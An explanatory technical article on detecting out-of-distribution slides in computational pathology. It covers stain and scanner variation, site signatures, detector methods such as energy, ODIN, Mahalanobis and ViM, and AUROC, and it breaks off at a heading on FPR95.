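# Out-of-distribution detection for computational pathology classifiers: the PatchCamelyon benchmark and the measurement of unseen-stain and unseen-site shift

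## Why would a pathology classifier need to recognise unfamiliar slides?

Computational pathology applies image analysis, today mostly deep neural networks, to digital scans of tissue. A typical classifier takes a small image of stained tissue and outputs a label such as "tumour" or "normal". Developers train it on slides from a few hospitals and hope that many more will use it. During use, out-of-distribution detection tries to identify images that differ from the training images, so that someone checks their labels before relying on them. A detector scores how unfamiliar each image is and flags the image if the score passes a threshold.

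A pathology classifier needs to recognise unfamiliar slides because slides are still made largely by hand, and two laboratories can make quite different-looking ones from the same piece of tissue.

### From tissue to label

*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of preparing a tissue sample. A surgeon removes the tissue, sometimes leaving burnt or crushed edges. Staff then fix it, usually in a formaldehyde solution that links proteins together and stops decay. Fixing it too briefly distorts the cells. A pathologist selects the pieces worth examining and may ink their margins. Alcohol and xylene remove the water, and paraffin wax replaces it. The position of each piece in the wax block determines which plane can be examined.

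A technician then slices the block at a thickness the laboratory chooses, generally between 2 and 5 microns. Shah, Polónia and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Tissue Thickness on Computational Quantification of Features*, tested the effect of thickness alone. They cut normal thyroid tissue from 16 patients at eight thicknesses from 0.5 to 10 microns, using the same technician, cutting machine, staining batch and scanner throughout. Thicker sections were darker and blurrier. Contrast and the brightness and texture of the nuclei differed significantly between 3-micron and 5-micron sections, so two laboratories that both follow normal practice can give a classifier images with measurably different nuclei.

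Unstained tissue slices are almost transparent, so labs routinely stain them with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most other tissue pink. Recipes and timings vary a good deal. In *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*, Ochi, Komura and colleagues (2024) stained near-identical sections under 13 H&E conditions to span this range, with haematoxylin baths lasting from under a minute to an hour, plus two overnight baths included as extremes that no clinic would use. After staining, labs put a thin glass cover over the slice, which can trap air bubbles.

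A scanner then digitises the entire glass slide as a whole-slide image. Scanners labelled 40× may record 0.25 or 0.5 microns per pixel, and they also differ in lens, sensor and file compression. The scanner may matter more than the common phrase "stain differences" suggests. In a study of sarcomas, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026), the colour profiles of image tiles grouped largely by scanner and much less by the institution that did the staining.

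A whole-slide image can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side, which is too large for most networks to process at once. Software therefore cuts it into small squares called patches, which the classifier labels one at a time. The pixel values in each patch reflect both the biology of the tissue and the way it was prepared and imaged, from the soak in formaldehyde to the file compression.

### Why the label arrives with confidence anyway

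Pathologists cope with most of this. If a slide is too poor to read, they can usually have its coverslip replaced or a new section cut from the block. Dammak and colleagues point out that an algorithm works on whatever file it receives and cannot request a better one.

Nor does the ordinary output of a classifier reveal that anything is wrong. The last layer of a two-class network computes a score *t* for "tumour" and a score *n* for "normal", and converts them into a probability:

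p(tumour) = 1 / (1 + e^−(t − n))

A difference of 4 between the scores gives a probability of about 98%. The probability depends only on which side of the learned boundary the image falls and how far from it, not on how close the image is to the training images. The two probabilities must also add up to one, so the output cannot be "neither". If a network has learned to treat dark nuclei as evidence of tumour, an overstained or thickly cut slide of healthy tissue could raise *t* and produce a confident wrong label.

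Lafarge, Pluim and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain-Invariant Representations of Histological Images*, trained a network to find nuclei on 12 slides. They then plotted its internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes, for patches of colon, a tissue absent from training. The colon patches formed a separate cluster, in a region where training had never shaped the network's behaviour. Such plots reduce many dimensions to two and can exaggerate gaps, so this is more an illustration than a proof. It is consistent with the common finding that networks make overconfident errors under changed conditions. Because of such errors, Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, want pathology models to be able to output "I don't know".

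### Two kinds of shift

A classifier might be trained to find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes on slides from one hospital. An in-distribution (ID) image comes from the same source and the same classes as the training data, such as a patch from a new patient at that hospital, prepared and scanned in the same way. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image has a source, appearance or class that the training data did not cover, such as a patch of prostate tissue.

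Covariate shift is a change in how images look that leaves the correct labels the same. If a hospital buys a new scanner, a metastasis may look paler or sharper, but "tumour" is still the correct label. Semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, so that no training label is correct. Oh and colleagues note that many breast datasets leave out borderline lesions and rare carcinoma subtypes because examples are scarce or hard to annotate. A classifier that sorts breast tissue into the common subtypes has no correct label for a slide that shows one of the missing subtypes.

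The boundary between covariate and semantic shift depends on the labels and on what doctors would do with them. Oh and colleagues discuss prostate biopsies that happen to contain some bowel tissue. They regard this as closer to covariate shift, since the correct label need not change, but accept that it becomes semantic if the finding would alter the patient's treatment. A new hospital can introduce both kinds of shift. Its dyes and scanner change the look of every slide, and its patients may be older or sicker, or have tumour types that were rare or absent in training.

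### What "unseen stain" can mean

Papers on this subject use "unseen stain" for at least three situations, and results from one do not carry over to the others.

In practice, the most common unfamiliar slides are those stained with H&E by another laboratory. In *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) compared H&E staining from 66 laboratories in 11 countries. Each laboratory received sections from the same blocks of skin, kidney and colon, all cut at 3 microns, and applied its routine stain. The colours varied drastically, even though one scanner digitised all the slides.

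A slide may also be stained with a different dye. Periodic acid–Schiff and Masson trichrome rely on other chemical properties of tissue, and immunohistochemistry uses antibodies to mark a particular protein, often in brown. The resulting images look very different from H&E. Oh and colleagues count "H&E against other dyes" among the easy comparisons in earlier detection studies. Success on this comparison is weak evidence that a detector would notice slightly redder eosin from a neighbouring hospital.

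Finally, the stain can drift within one laboratory. Dye solutions degrade, and temperature and storage time matter, according to *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* (2026). In *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024) measured the drift by running slides that carried a dye-absorbing film through three staining machines of the same model, on the same protocol, in one clinical laboratory. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 6–9% within each machine at a single moment and 23–30% over five working days.

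Those figures probably overstate how much tissue varies, because in a separate experiment the film's colour varied more than that of liver sections stained alongside it. The UK's National Pathology Imaging Co-operative, NPIC (2023), used the same film to compare eight laboratories over ten days, and reported in a conference poster that variation averaged 11% within a laboratory and 26% between laboratories. The drift within a laboratory was smaller than the differences between laboratories but not negligible, and in the single laboratory that Dunn and colleagues studied it was about as large as those differences. Some of the spread in the 66-laboratory collection may therefore reflect which day each laboratory did the staining, since the collection holds only one section of each tissue per laboratory.

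### Camelyon17-WILDS and the cost of a new hospital

Differences in colour would matter little if classifiers ignored them. The best-known test of whether they do is Camelyon17-WILDS, one of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, assembled to study naturally occurring shifts. It holds roughly 450,000 patches from 50 whole-slide images of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Each patch measures 96 by 96 pixels, and its label records whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. (PatchCamelyon, the older dataset at the centre of many detection studies, has a similar format but draws on only two hospitals.)

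The patches are split by hospital, with three hospitals supplying the training patches, a fourth supplying patches for choosing among models, and a fifth supplying the test patches. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. They trained a standard network, DenseNet-121, from scratch ten times with different random starting points. Half the patches in every split contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

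| Patches from | Number of patches | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals (held-out patches) | 33,560 | 93.2% | 5.2 |
| The validation hospital | 34,904 | 84.9% | 3.1 |
| The test hospital | 85,054 | 70.3% | 6.4 |

Later models have narrowed the gap considerably, but this baseline still helps explain how the drop arose. To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of the drop. Some of the 23-point difference from 93.2% must reflect new slides and new patients rather than a new hospital, because the held-out patches from the training hospitals come from the same slides used in training.

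The spread across the ten runs matters at least as much as the average. The networks differed only in their random initialisation, yet their accuracy at the test hospital varied widely, and results at the validation hospital did not reliably predict which networks would do well there. A developer can therefore have a network that performs well on all the available data and still not know whether it will fail at the next site. This is much of the reason to check incoming slides as well as the model.

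### Site signatures

Hospitals leave traces in their images, which researchers call site signatures. A network can learn to use these traces to make predictions, which researchers call a shortcut. For example, if one hospital treats mostly advanced cancers and also stains its slides heavily, a network trained to predict cancer stage can score well by using how heavily a slide is stained.

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted a slide. The slides came from more than 3,000 patients with six cancer types in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive to which many hospitals contributed. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network ranks a random slide from a given hospital above a random slide from elsewhere; 0.5 is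 guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients had an AUROC of 0.623, so differences between patient populations explain little of this performance. After stain normalisation, which adjusts colours towards a common standard, the average was still above 0.85 for every cancer.

Howard and colleagues tested whether networks rely on recognising the hospital a slide came from. They trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, using two kinds of cross-validation. In the ordinary kind, slides from one hospital could appear in both the training and test sets. In the other, all slides from a hospital stayed in the same set. Separating the hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average, and 20 of the 56 features that had seemed predictable no longer were. For genetic ancestry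 predicted from breast cancer slides, the AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.507, so the prediction had depended almost entirely on recognising the hospital. The AUROC fell much less for features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade.

The study cautions that separating hospitals can also remove a true biological association if it exists at only one of them. The signature itself is hard to doubt. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) covers 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions in the same archive. It reports that features from a network pretrained only on non-medical images identified the source institution with 70% accuracy, and that accuracy rose to over 86% with a network trained to classify cancers on that archive.

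A classifier that uses stain as a shortcut for disease fails without warning at a new hospital, where the old link between the two no longer holds. The signatures that hospitals leave on their slides may still help detect unfamiliar ones, since they show that the features of ordinary networks carry information about where a slide came from. But detecting an unknown hospital is harder than telling known ones apart, because the network has no labelled examples of the unknown hospital.

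### What a flag is for

A flag is useful only if someone acts on it. The simplest response is to withhold the classifier's label and send the slide to a pathologist, as would happen without the software. Rescanning may fix blur, while a bubble may require a new coverslip and a fold may require a new section. Repeating the slide doesn't help when the cause is the laboratory's usual preparation method, because the new slide will look just as unfamiliar. In that case, the developers need slides from that laboratory to test or retrain the classifier. An unfamiliarity score alone doesn't distinguish these causes, so a person has to examine the slide.

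Failing to flag an unfamiliar slide does harm only when the classifier gets it wrong. A confident error then enters the patient's record without a warning, and an overlooked metastasis can change the treatment. Such errors are also likely to recur, since a new scanner or a bad batch of dye affects every slide scanned or stained with it.

False alarms take up pathologists' time, and saving that time is one of the main reasons for using the software. If a laboratory scans 500 ordinary slides a day and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, pathologists have to read 25 slides a day manually in full. The problem is worse when the detector checks individual patches. If a slide yields 5,000 patches and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, a normal slide will have about 50 flags, so the laboratory also needs a rule for how many flagged patches make a slide suspect. If that number is too low, staff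 will probably learn to click past the warnings, including the few that matter.

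## How does a detector decide that an image is unfamiliar?

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the unfamiliarity score, and the method largely determines which unfamiliar images they can detect. Developers usually use held-out in-distribution images to set the score above which the detector flags an image, for example at the value that 95% of those images score below.

Each layer of a classifier computes a new set of features from those of the layer before. ResNet-50, a network common in pathology, ends with a list of 2,048 features, *h*. Its final layer turns that list into the scores *t* for tumour and *n* for normal, known as logits:

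t = w_t · h + b_t

n = w_n · h + b_n

Here w_t and w_n are lists of learned weights, and b_t and b_n are learned constants. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. A detector can use the probabilities, the logits, the list *h*, or features from earlier layers. Most detectors are post-hoc, meaning they are added to a finished classifier without retraining it. Many papers define scores that are high for familiar images, but reversing the sign gives an unfamiliarity score and changes nothing else.

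### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detector flags images on which the classifier has low confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it as a baseline:

unfamiliarity = 1 − (largest softmax probability)

A classifier's probabilities can be poor estimates of how often it is right and still rank images usefully. In one experiment, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Its confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because it was usually higher on real digits.

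The ranking fails when the classifier is more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, describes a network that recognises surgical instruments in gallbladder operations. Its average confidence was 79% when it labelled familiar frames "grasper" and 94% when it gave that label to frames of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. A detector that flags low confidence would tend to flag the familiar frames first.

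Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so it loses their overall level. The maximum-logit detector keeps some of that information by using −max(t, n) as the score. Energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced as a detector, combines all the logits:

E = −log(e^t + e^n)

The general energy formula has one term per class and an adjustable temperature, which is usually 1. The sum inside the logarithm is the denominator of the softmax formula (*Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). Large logits give low energy, and the detector flags images with high energy. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one had similar confidences (1.0 and 0.99) but clearly different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

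Liu and colleagues compared energy with softmax confidence on six sets of unfamiliar photographs, using thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. On average, softmax confidence wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar photographs, and energy 33%. But energy did worse on photographs of textures, with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.885 for softmax.

ODIN, from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), also starts from softmax confidence but tries to pull familiar and unfamiliar images further apart. It works in four steps:

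1. Divide the logits by a temperature T, which makes the probabilities less extreme.
2. Calculate in which direction each pixel would have to change to raise the largest probability.
3. Shift every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction.
4. Run the altered image through the network and flag it if the largest probability is low.

ODIN relies on the input perturbation raising confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Its weakness is that T and ε are hard to choose without OOD images. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original procedure tried 21 values of ε on a validation set that was half ID and half OOD, and repeated the search for every OOD dataset. A hospital can't do this for a future scanner because it has no images from it yet. Scores obtained this way therefore measure how well ODIN works when developers already have examples of the distribution shift.

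### Why tumour versus normal is a special case

With two classes, detectors based on the largest softmax probability, temperature scaling and entropy all rank images identically, so they have the same AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. Let g = t − n be the gap between the logits. The largest softmax probability is 1 / (1 + e^−|g|), which depends only on the size of the gap and rises with it. Dividing the logits by a temperature T replaces |g| with |g|/T, which changes the probabilities but not the order of the images. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, falls steadily as |g| grows, so it gives the same ranking.

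This stops being true with a third class. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum but different entropies.

The results of Gutbrod and colleagues show both cases. Their classifier of brain scans has two classes, Alzheimer's disease and normal cognition. On scans from an unfamiliar scanner, softmax confidence, temperature scaling and a generalised form of entropy all had an AUROC of 0.5454. In their three-class task on dividing cells, the three detectors had slightly different values. A study of tumour versus normal that lists softmax, entropy and temperature scaling as separate methods has therefore tested one method three times. (Small differences can still appear through rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic the probability becomes exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17, which creates ties.)

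With two classes, the temperature in ODIN also has no effect on the direction in which each pixel moves or on the final ranking, so only the pixel shift distinguishes ODIN from plain softmax confidence.

Energy can differ. Take one patch with logits (4, −4) and another with logits (9, 1). Both have a gap of 8 and a confidence of 0.9997. The values of log(e^t + e^n) are about 4 and 9, so energy ranks the (4, −4) patch as more unfamiliar. Rewriting the formula shows where the difference comes from:

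log(e^t + e^n) = (t + n)/2 + log(e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2))

The last term depends only on the gap between the two logits, so anything energy adds to softmax confidence must come from their average, (t + n)/2. The maximum logit gives nearly the same information as energy, since it is always within log 2, or about 0.69, of log(e^t + e^n). In the brain-scan task, energy had an AUROC of 0.479 and maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.481.

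This average may be uninformative because the usual training loss depends only on the gap. Each update in ordinary gradient descent therefore moves w_t and w_n by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum keeps its random initial value, apart from any weight decay. This makes the average logit an arbitrary mixture of the features. It may change on unfamiliar slides, but nothing in training makes it do so.

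Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images. With two classes, this happens mainly because training widens the gap between the two logits, which softmax confidence already reflects. They also propose fine-tuning the classifier with example OOD images, penalising high energy on ID images and low energy on OOD ones. This trains the level of the logits directly, but it requires retraining and finding suitable examples.

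Many two-class networks have a single output, g, instead of one logit per class. Setting the other logit to zero makes the energy −log(1 + e^g). This is highest for patches that the network confidently classifies as normal, so the detector would flag healthy tissue as unfamiliar.

### Distance from the training features

The two logits depend on only two directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space, so *h* can change along any of the other 2,046 without altering either logit. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) use this argument to explain why scores computed from the output miss some unfamiliar images that are easy to identify from the features. They cite earlier work that changed images drastically while the classifier's confidence stayed high.

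Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far *h* lies from the training features. They first run the training images through the network and compute the average feature list μ_c of each class *c*. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. For a new image, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class *c* is:

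d² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The unfamiliarity score is the image's distance to the nearest class. Multiplying by the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. A patch that differs from the class average by (2, 0) has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. A patch that differs by (0, 2) has a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16, although both are the same ordinary distance from the average. The first feature might reflect how crowded the nuclei are, and the second how red the eosin is at a laboratory with steady staining. The redder patch would then be unusual, unlike the crowded one. If the training slides came from many laboratories and the variance of redness were also 4, the redder patch would have a squared distance of only 1.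 Varied training slides therefore make this detector more tolerant of stain variation, which is reasonable as long as the classifier has become more tolerant too.

The method treats each class as a single bell-shaped cloud of features. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds, with a shared covariance, would produce exactly the probabilities of a softmax classifier. But other shapes can produce them too. The "normal" class in lymph node slides includes lymphocytes, fat and connective tissue, which probably form several clumps. The class average could fall in the empty space between them, where an unfamiliar patch would get a low score.

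Much of the Mahalanobis distance's published performance also came from additions to the basic method. Lee and colleagues trained a network on everyday photographs and tested it on pictures of house numbers, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs. Softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers, the plain Mahalanobis distance 55%, and ODIN 87%. Adding an ODIN-like pixel shift raised the Mahalanobis figure to 92%, and combining several layers as well raised it to 96%.

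*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud, so its method also works when the training images form several clumps. The method scales every feature list to length 1, measures the distance from the new image to each training image, and uses the distance to the *k*-th nearest as the score. If *k* is 5, an image is familiar when at least five training images lie close to it. A few mislabelled or damaged training patches can cause errors by making similar images look familiar, especially when *k* is small. The detector also has to store the features of the training images, which takes about 2 gigabytes for 250,000 patches with 2,048 features each.

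Wang and colleagues describe a detector called Residual, which relies on the fact that features vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. It measures features from a point at which all the logits are zero, and finds the directions in which the training features extend furthest from that point. These directions form the principal subspace. The score is the length of whatever part of a new image's features lies outside it:

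r = ‖h′ − (projection of h′ onto the principal subspace)‖

where h′ is *h* measured from the zero-logit point. To reuse the two-feature example, with the class average at that point and the wide-ranging feature as the principal subspace, the patch at (2, 0) has a residual of 0 and the patch at (0, 2) has a residual of 2. A patch at (50, 0) also has a residual of 0. This is the method's blind spot: it misses an extreme value if the value lies in a direction in which training images commonly vary.

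Residual takes no account of which class an image resembles, so Wang and colleagues combined it with the logits in a detector called ViM, short for virtual-logit matching. It turns the residual into the logit of an invented "unfamiliar" class. Because logits and residuals come in different units, ViM multiplies the residual by a constant α, the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual. The score is the softmax probability of the invented class:

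ViM = e^(αr) / (e^t + e^n + e^(αr))

Suppose the largest logit averages 8 on the training images and the residual averages 2, so α is 4. A patch with logits (9, 1) and a residual of 2 has a ViM score of about 0.27. If its residual were 4, the score would exceed 0.999. Wang and colleagues show that ViM ranks images in the same order as the sum of αr and the energy. Unusually large logits on an unfamiliar image can therefore cancel a large residual.

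### Why early layers matter for stain and scanner

The list *h* may have lost much of the evidence that a patch's stain is unfamiliar. The earliest layers of an image network compute simple local patterns such as edges, colour contrasts and fine textures. Later layers combine these into larger patterns that help predict the label. Training strengthens features that separate tumour from normal tissue but does nothing to preserve the others. If both classes contain pale and dark slides, or if developers randomly recolour patches during training, a network that does not use colour will do better, and *h* will contain less information about colour.

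Gutbrod and colleagues saw something similar in their surgical videos. Smoke in the background had little effect on the late features of a network trained to recognise instruments. They suggest that the same smoke would have had a larger effect if the task had been to recognise organs.

A new stain or scanner should therefore show up in the early layers whatever the classifier's task is. It should change *h* only to the extent that *h* still encodes colour and texture after training, and the logits only if those changes also shift the evidence for tumour or normal. A new type of tumour on slides from a familiar laboratory has ordinary colours and edges, so it should differ little in the early layers, and any difference is more likely to appear in later features.

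Lee and colleagues found that early layers often separated familiar from unfamiliar photographs better than the last one did. Their multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector makes use of this. At each layer it averages every feature over the whole image, which leaves a rough summary of colour and texture without their positions. It then computes a separate Mahalanobis score for each layer, including the small pixel shift, and adds the scores up:

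score = α₁d₁² + α₂d₂² + … + α_L d_L²

The weights α₁ to α_L, one for each of the L layers, come from a logistic regression fitted to validation images.

Gutbrod and colleagues' results on dividing cells fit the prediction. The multi-layer detector had an AUROC of 0.715 for a different tumour type from the same laboratory and scanner, and 0.990 for a tumour that also came from a different species, institution and scanner. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of early layers, because the detector's weights were fitted to a mixture of ID and OOD images that included examples of the kinds of shift on which it was tested.

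Research on site signatures shows that late features retain some traces of the laboratory, but a distance measured across 2,048 features can easily dilute a difference that affects only a few of them. A detector that relies on early layers, however, will flag many slides that the classifier handles well if the classifier has learned to ignore a change of colour, because its labels should stay accurate after the change.

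### Rebuilding the image

Another family ignores the classifier and trains a second network on ID images alone. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from that list. Developers train it to make the rebuilt image as close as possible to the original. The usual score is the average squared difference between the original pixels *x* and the rebuilt pixels *x̂*:

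unfamiliarity = mean of (x − x̂)²

A reconstruction-based detector compresses an image into a short list of numbers, rebuilds the image from that list, and treats a large error as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training images, and it should rebuild images that lack them less accurately. The method typically fails on images that are easy to rebuild for some other reason. A blurred or nearly blank patch has little fine detail to lose, so its error may be smaller than that of a sharp patch of ordinary tissue.

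A variational autoencoder describes each image by a range of possible short lists of numbers instead of a single list. The detector can then estimate how probable an image is under the model and flag improbable ones. Liu and colleagues note that earlier research had found such probabilities unreliable for OOD detection.

A variational autoencoder can also take features as input instead of pixels. In *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*, Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues (2025) convert each patch to features with a pretrained network. They then train the variational autoencoder and a slide classifier together on those features and compute a score for the whole slide. With lymph node slides as the familiar data, the detector separated them perfectly from prostate slides, though this is an easy comparison because the two tissues look quite different.

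A detector can add noise to the image, use a diffusion model trained on ID images to remove it, and compare the result with the original. The model should replace unfamiliar structures with familiar ones. The amount of noise is hard to choose because too little leaves the unfamiliar structure in place, while too much also destroys the ordinary details of familiar tissue, so that everything looks changed. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues mention two such methods that researchers have considered for pathology, AnoDDPM and AnoLDM.

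### Disagreement between networks

Networks trained on the same slides from different random starting points tend to agree on familiar images. They may differ on unfamiliar ones, because the training images did not determine what the output should be there. A deep ensemble runs M such networks and averages their probabilities:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

The detector can then use the confidence or the entropy of the average, which again rank images identically when there are two classes. Oh and colleagues also test mutual information, which is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the individual networks. This score is high only when the networks give different probabilities, so it stays low if they are all similarly uncertain. For example, the average is 0.5 whether four networks all give a probability of 0.5 or two give 0.99 and two give 0.01. The mutual information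 is 0 in the first case and about 0.64 in the second, close to its maximum of 0.69.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout sets a random selection of features to zero. Developers normally use it only in training, but here they leave it on, run the same image through the network many times, and average the results.

Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020), in *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?*, compared ensembles and dropout on lymph node images. They trained networks to find metastases of breast adenocarcinoma, and used squamous cell carcinoma from the head and neck as the unfamiliar cancer. For detecting the unfamiliar cancer, softmax confidence from one network had an AUROC of 0.641, an ensemble of five networks had 0.732, and dropout with 50 runs had 0.598. They concluded that dropout produced too weak an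 ensemble. They had applied it only just before the final layer, so all 50 runs used the same features, and differences between runs could not reflect information that earlier layers had discarded.

Separately trained networks can still make the same mistakes. They train on the same slides and usually share a design, so they may learn the same shortcut and apply it to unfamiliar slides with equal confidence. Oh and colleagues warn that an ensemble's uncertainty can be falsely low on images far from the training data. Training and running an ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation as a single network.

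### Learning from examples of unfamiliar images

If developers have examples of OOD images, they can simply train a classifier to tell them from ID ones. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, did this with the late features of the original classifier. The output is a probability that the image is unfamiliar:

unfamiliarity = 1 / (1 + e^−(v · h + a))

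Here *v* is a list of weights and *a* is a constant, both learned from the examples. Of the methods they tried, this one had the best average accuracy across chest X-rays, retinal photographs and lymph node patches, and they recommend it as the default for medical images.

The result depends on which OOD examples the developers have for training. Cao and colleagues tested the detector on different OOD datasets from those used to train it, which is a fairer test than using two halves of the same dataset. They suspect that it did well partly because they had trained it on several OOD datasets. A detector trained to separate sharp patches from blurred ones may learn only to recognize sharpness, and could then classify a sharp patch with an unfamiliar stain as familiar. In the hardest test, where the unfamiliar images were chest X-rays of diseases absent from training, no method, including this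 one, consistently did significantly better than guessing.

### What each detector needs

Every detector needs some ID images to set its threshold. Beyond that, requirements vary a good deal.

| Detector | What it uses | What it needs besides the classifier | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, entropy | Probabilities | Nothing | High confidence on unfamiliar images |
| Maximum logit, energy | Logits | Nothing | Large logits on unfamiliar images |
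| ODIN | Probabilities and pixel gradients | Example OOD images for tuning | Settings that don't suit a different shift |
| Mahalanobis distance | Late features | Labelled training images, once | Classes made up of several clumps |
| k-nearest neighbours | Late features | Stored features of the training images | Damaged training patches that make similar damage look familiar |
| Residual | Late features | Training images, once | Extreme values in common directions |
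| ViM | Late features and logits | Training images, once | Large logits that cancel the residual |
| Multi-layer Mahalanobis | Features from many layers | Labelled training images and example OOD images | New tumour types with familiar staining |
| Autoencoder, diffusion model | Pixels or features | Training images and a second model | Images that are easy to rebuild |
| Deep ensemble | Probabilities from several networks | Several trained networks | Confident agreement on a wrong label |
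| Monte Carlo dropout | Probabilities from repeated runs | A network with dropout | Too little variation between runs |
| Binary classifier | Late features | ID images and example OOD images | OOD images unlike the examples |

These requirements can rule out a detector however accurate it is. A hospital whose software reports only a label and a probability can use softmax confidence and little else, unless it trains a separate model on its own slides. The manufacturer has more options, but may not be allowed to share patients' images. It needs to supply only the class averages and the covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis detector, but nearest neighbours requires features from individual patients' slides.

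## What do AUROC and the false positive rate at 95% recall measure?

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more OOD images but also flags more ID images by mistake, so a fair comparison of detectors has to account for both effects. Almost every study reports AUROC, and most add FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% recall. Unlike AUROC, FPR95 is defined in two ways, which can give very different numbers for the same detector.

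### The ROC curve

Suppose a detector gives four ID images unfamiliarity scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and two OOD images scores of 0.5 and 0.9. With a threshold above 0.9, it flags nothing. Lowering the threshold past 0.9 catches one of the two OOD images. Lowering it past 0.8 and 0.6 adds two false alarms, and lowering it past 0.5 catches the other OOD image. Lowering it past 0.3 and 0.1 adds the last two ID images as false alarms.

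The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has one point for each threshold. The horizontal coordinate is the share of ID images flagged, and the vertical coordinate is the share of OOD images flagged. In this example, the curve goes up from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), right to (0.5, 0.5), up to (0.5, 1) and right to (1, 1).

AUROC is the area under this curve, here 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Each ID image moves the curve one quarter of the way to the right, and the height of the curve at that step is the share of OOD images that scored higher than that ID image. The area is therefore the average of those shares, which is the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since the OOD image has the higher score in six of the eight possible pairs. A tie counts as half a pair:

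AUROC = P(s_OOD > s_ID) + ½ P(s_OOD = s_ID)

The number of OOD images makes no difference in itself. Copying each of them a hundred times would leave the AUROC at 0.75.

### What 0.5 and lower values mean

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means that ID images tend to get higher unfamiliarity scores than OOD images. In the surgical videos of Gutbrod and colleagues, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.24 for frames with a medium amount of smoke.

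Reversing the sign of such a score would turn an AUROC of 0.24 into 0.76. Developers can only know that the sign is wrong if they have OOD examples, and the right sign for one shift may be wrong for another. With the same surgical classifier, ODIN averaged 0.34 on smoky frames and 0.72 on images from unrelated procedures. Reversing its sign would raise the first figure to 0.66 and lower the second to 0.28.

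A score with an AUROC of 0.5 can still be useful. Suppose ID and OOD scores both follow normal distributions with the same mean, but the OOD scores have twice the standard deviation. The AUROC is 0.5, but a threshold that flags 5% of ID images would flag about 20% of OOD images, because more of them have extreme scores.

A high AUROC shows that two groups of images have different scores, but not why. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that learn by trial and error, includes a check on recordings of a simulated lunar lander in which nothing abnormal happened. Labelling the later part of each recording "anomalous" anyway gave one detector an AUROC of 0.81, presumably because its score changed during any landing. The main results therefore compare each anomalous moment with a normal moment at the same point in time, and the same detector then averages only 0.54. Similarly,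 if the OOD slides contain more tumour than the ID slides, a score that merely rises with tumour will look like a good detector of new hospitals.

### The two versions of FPR95

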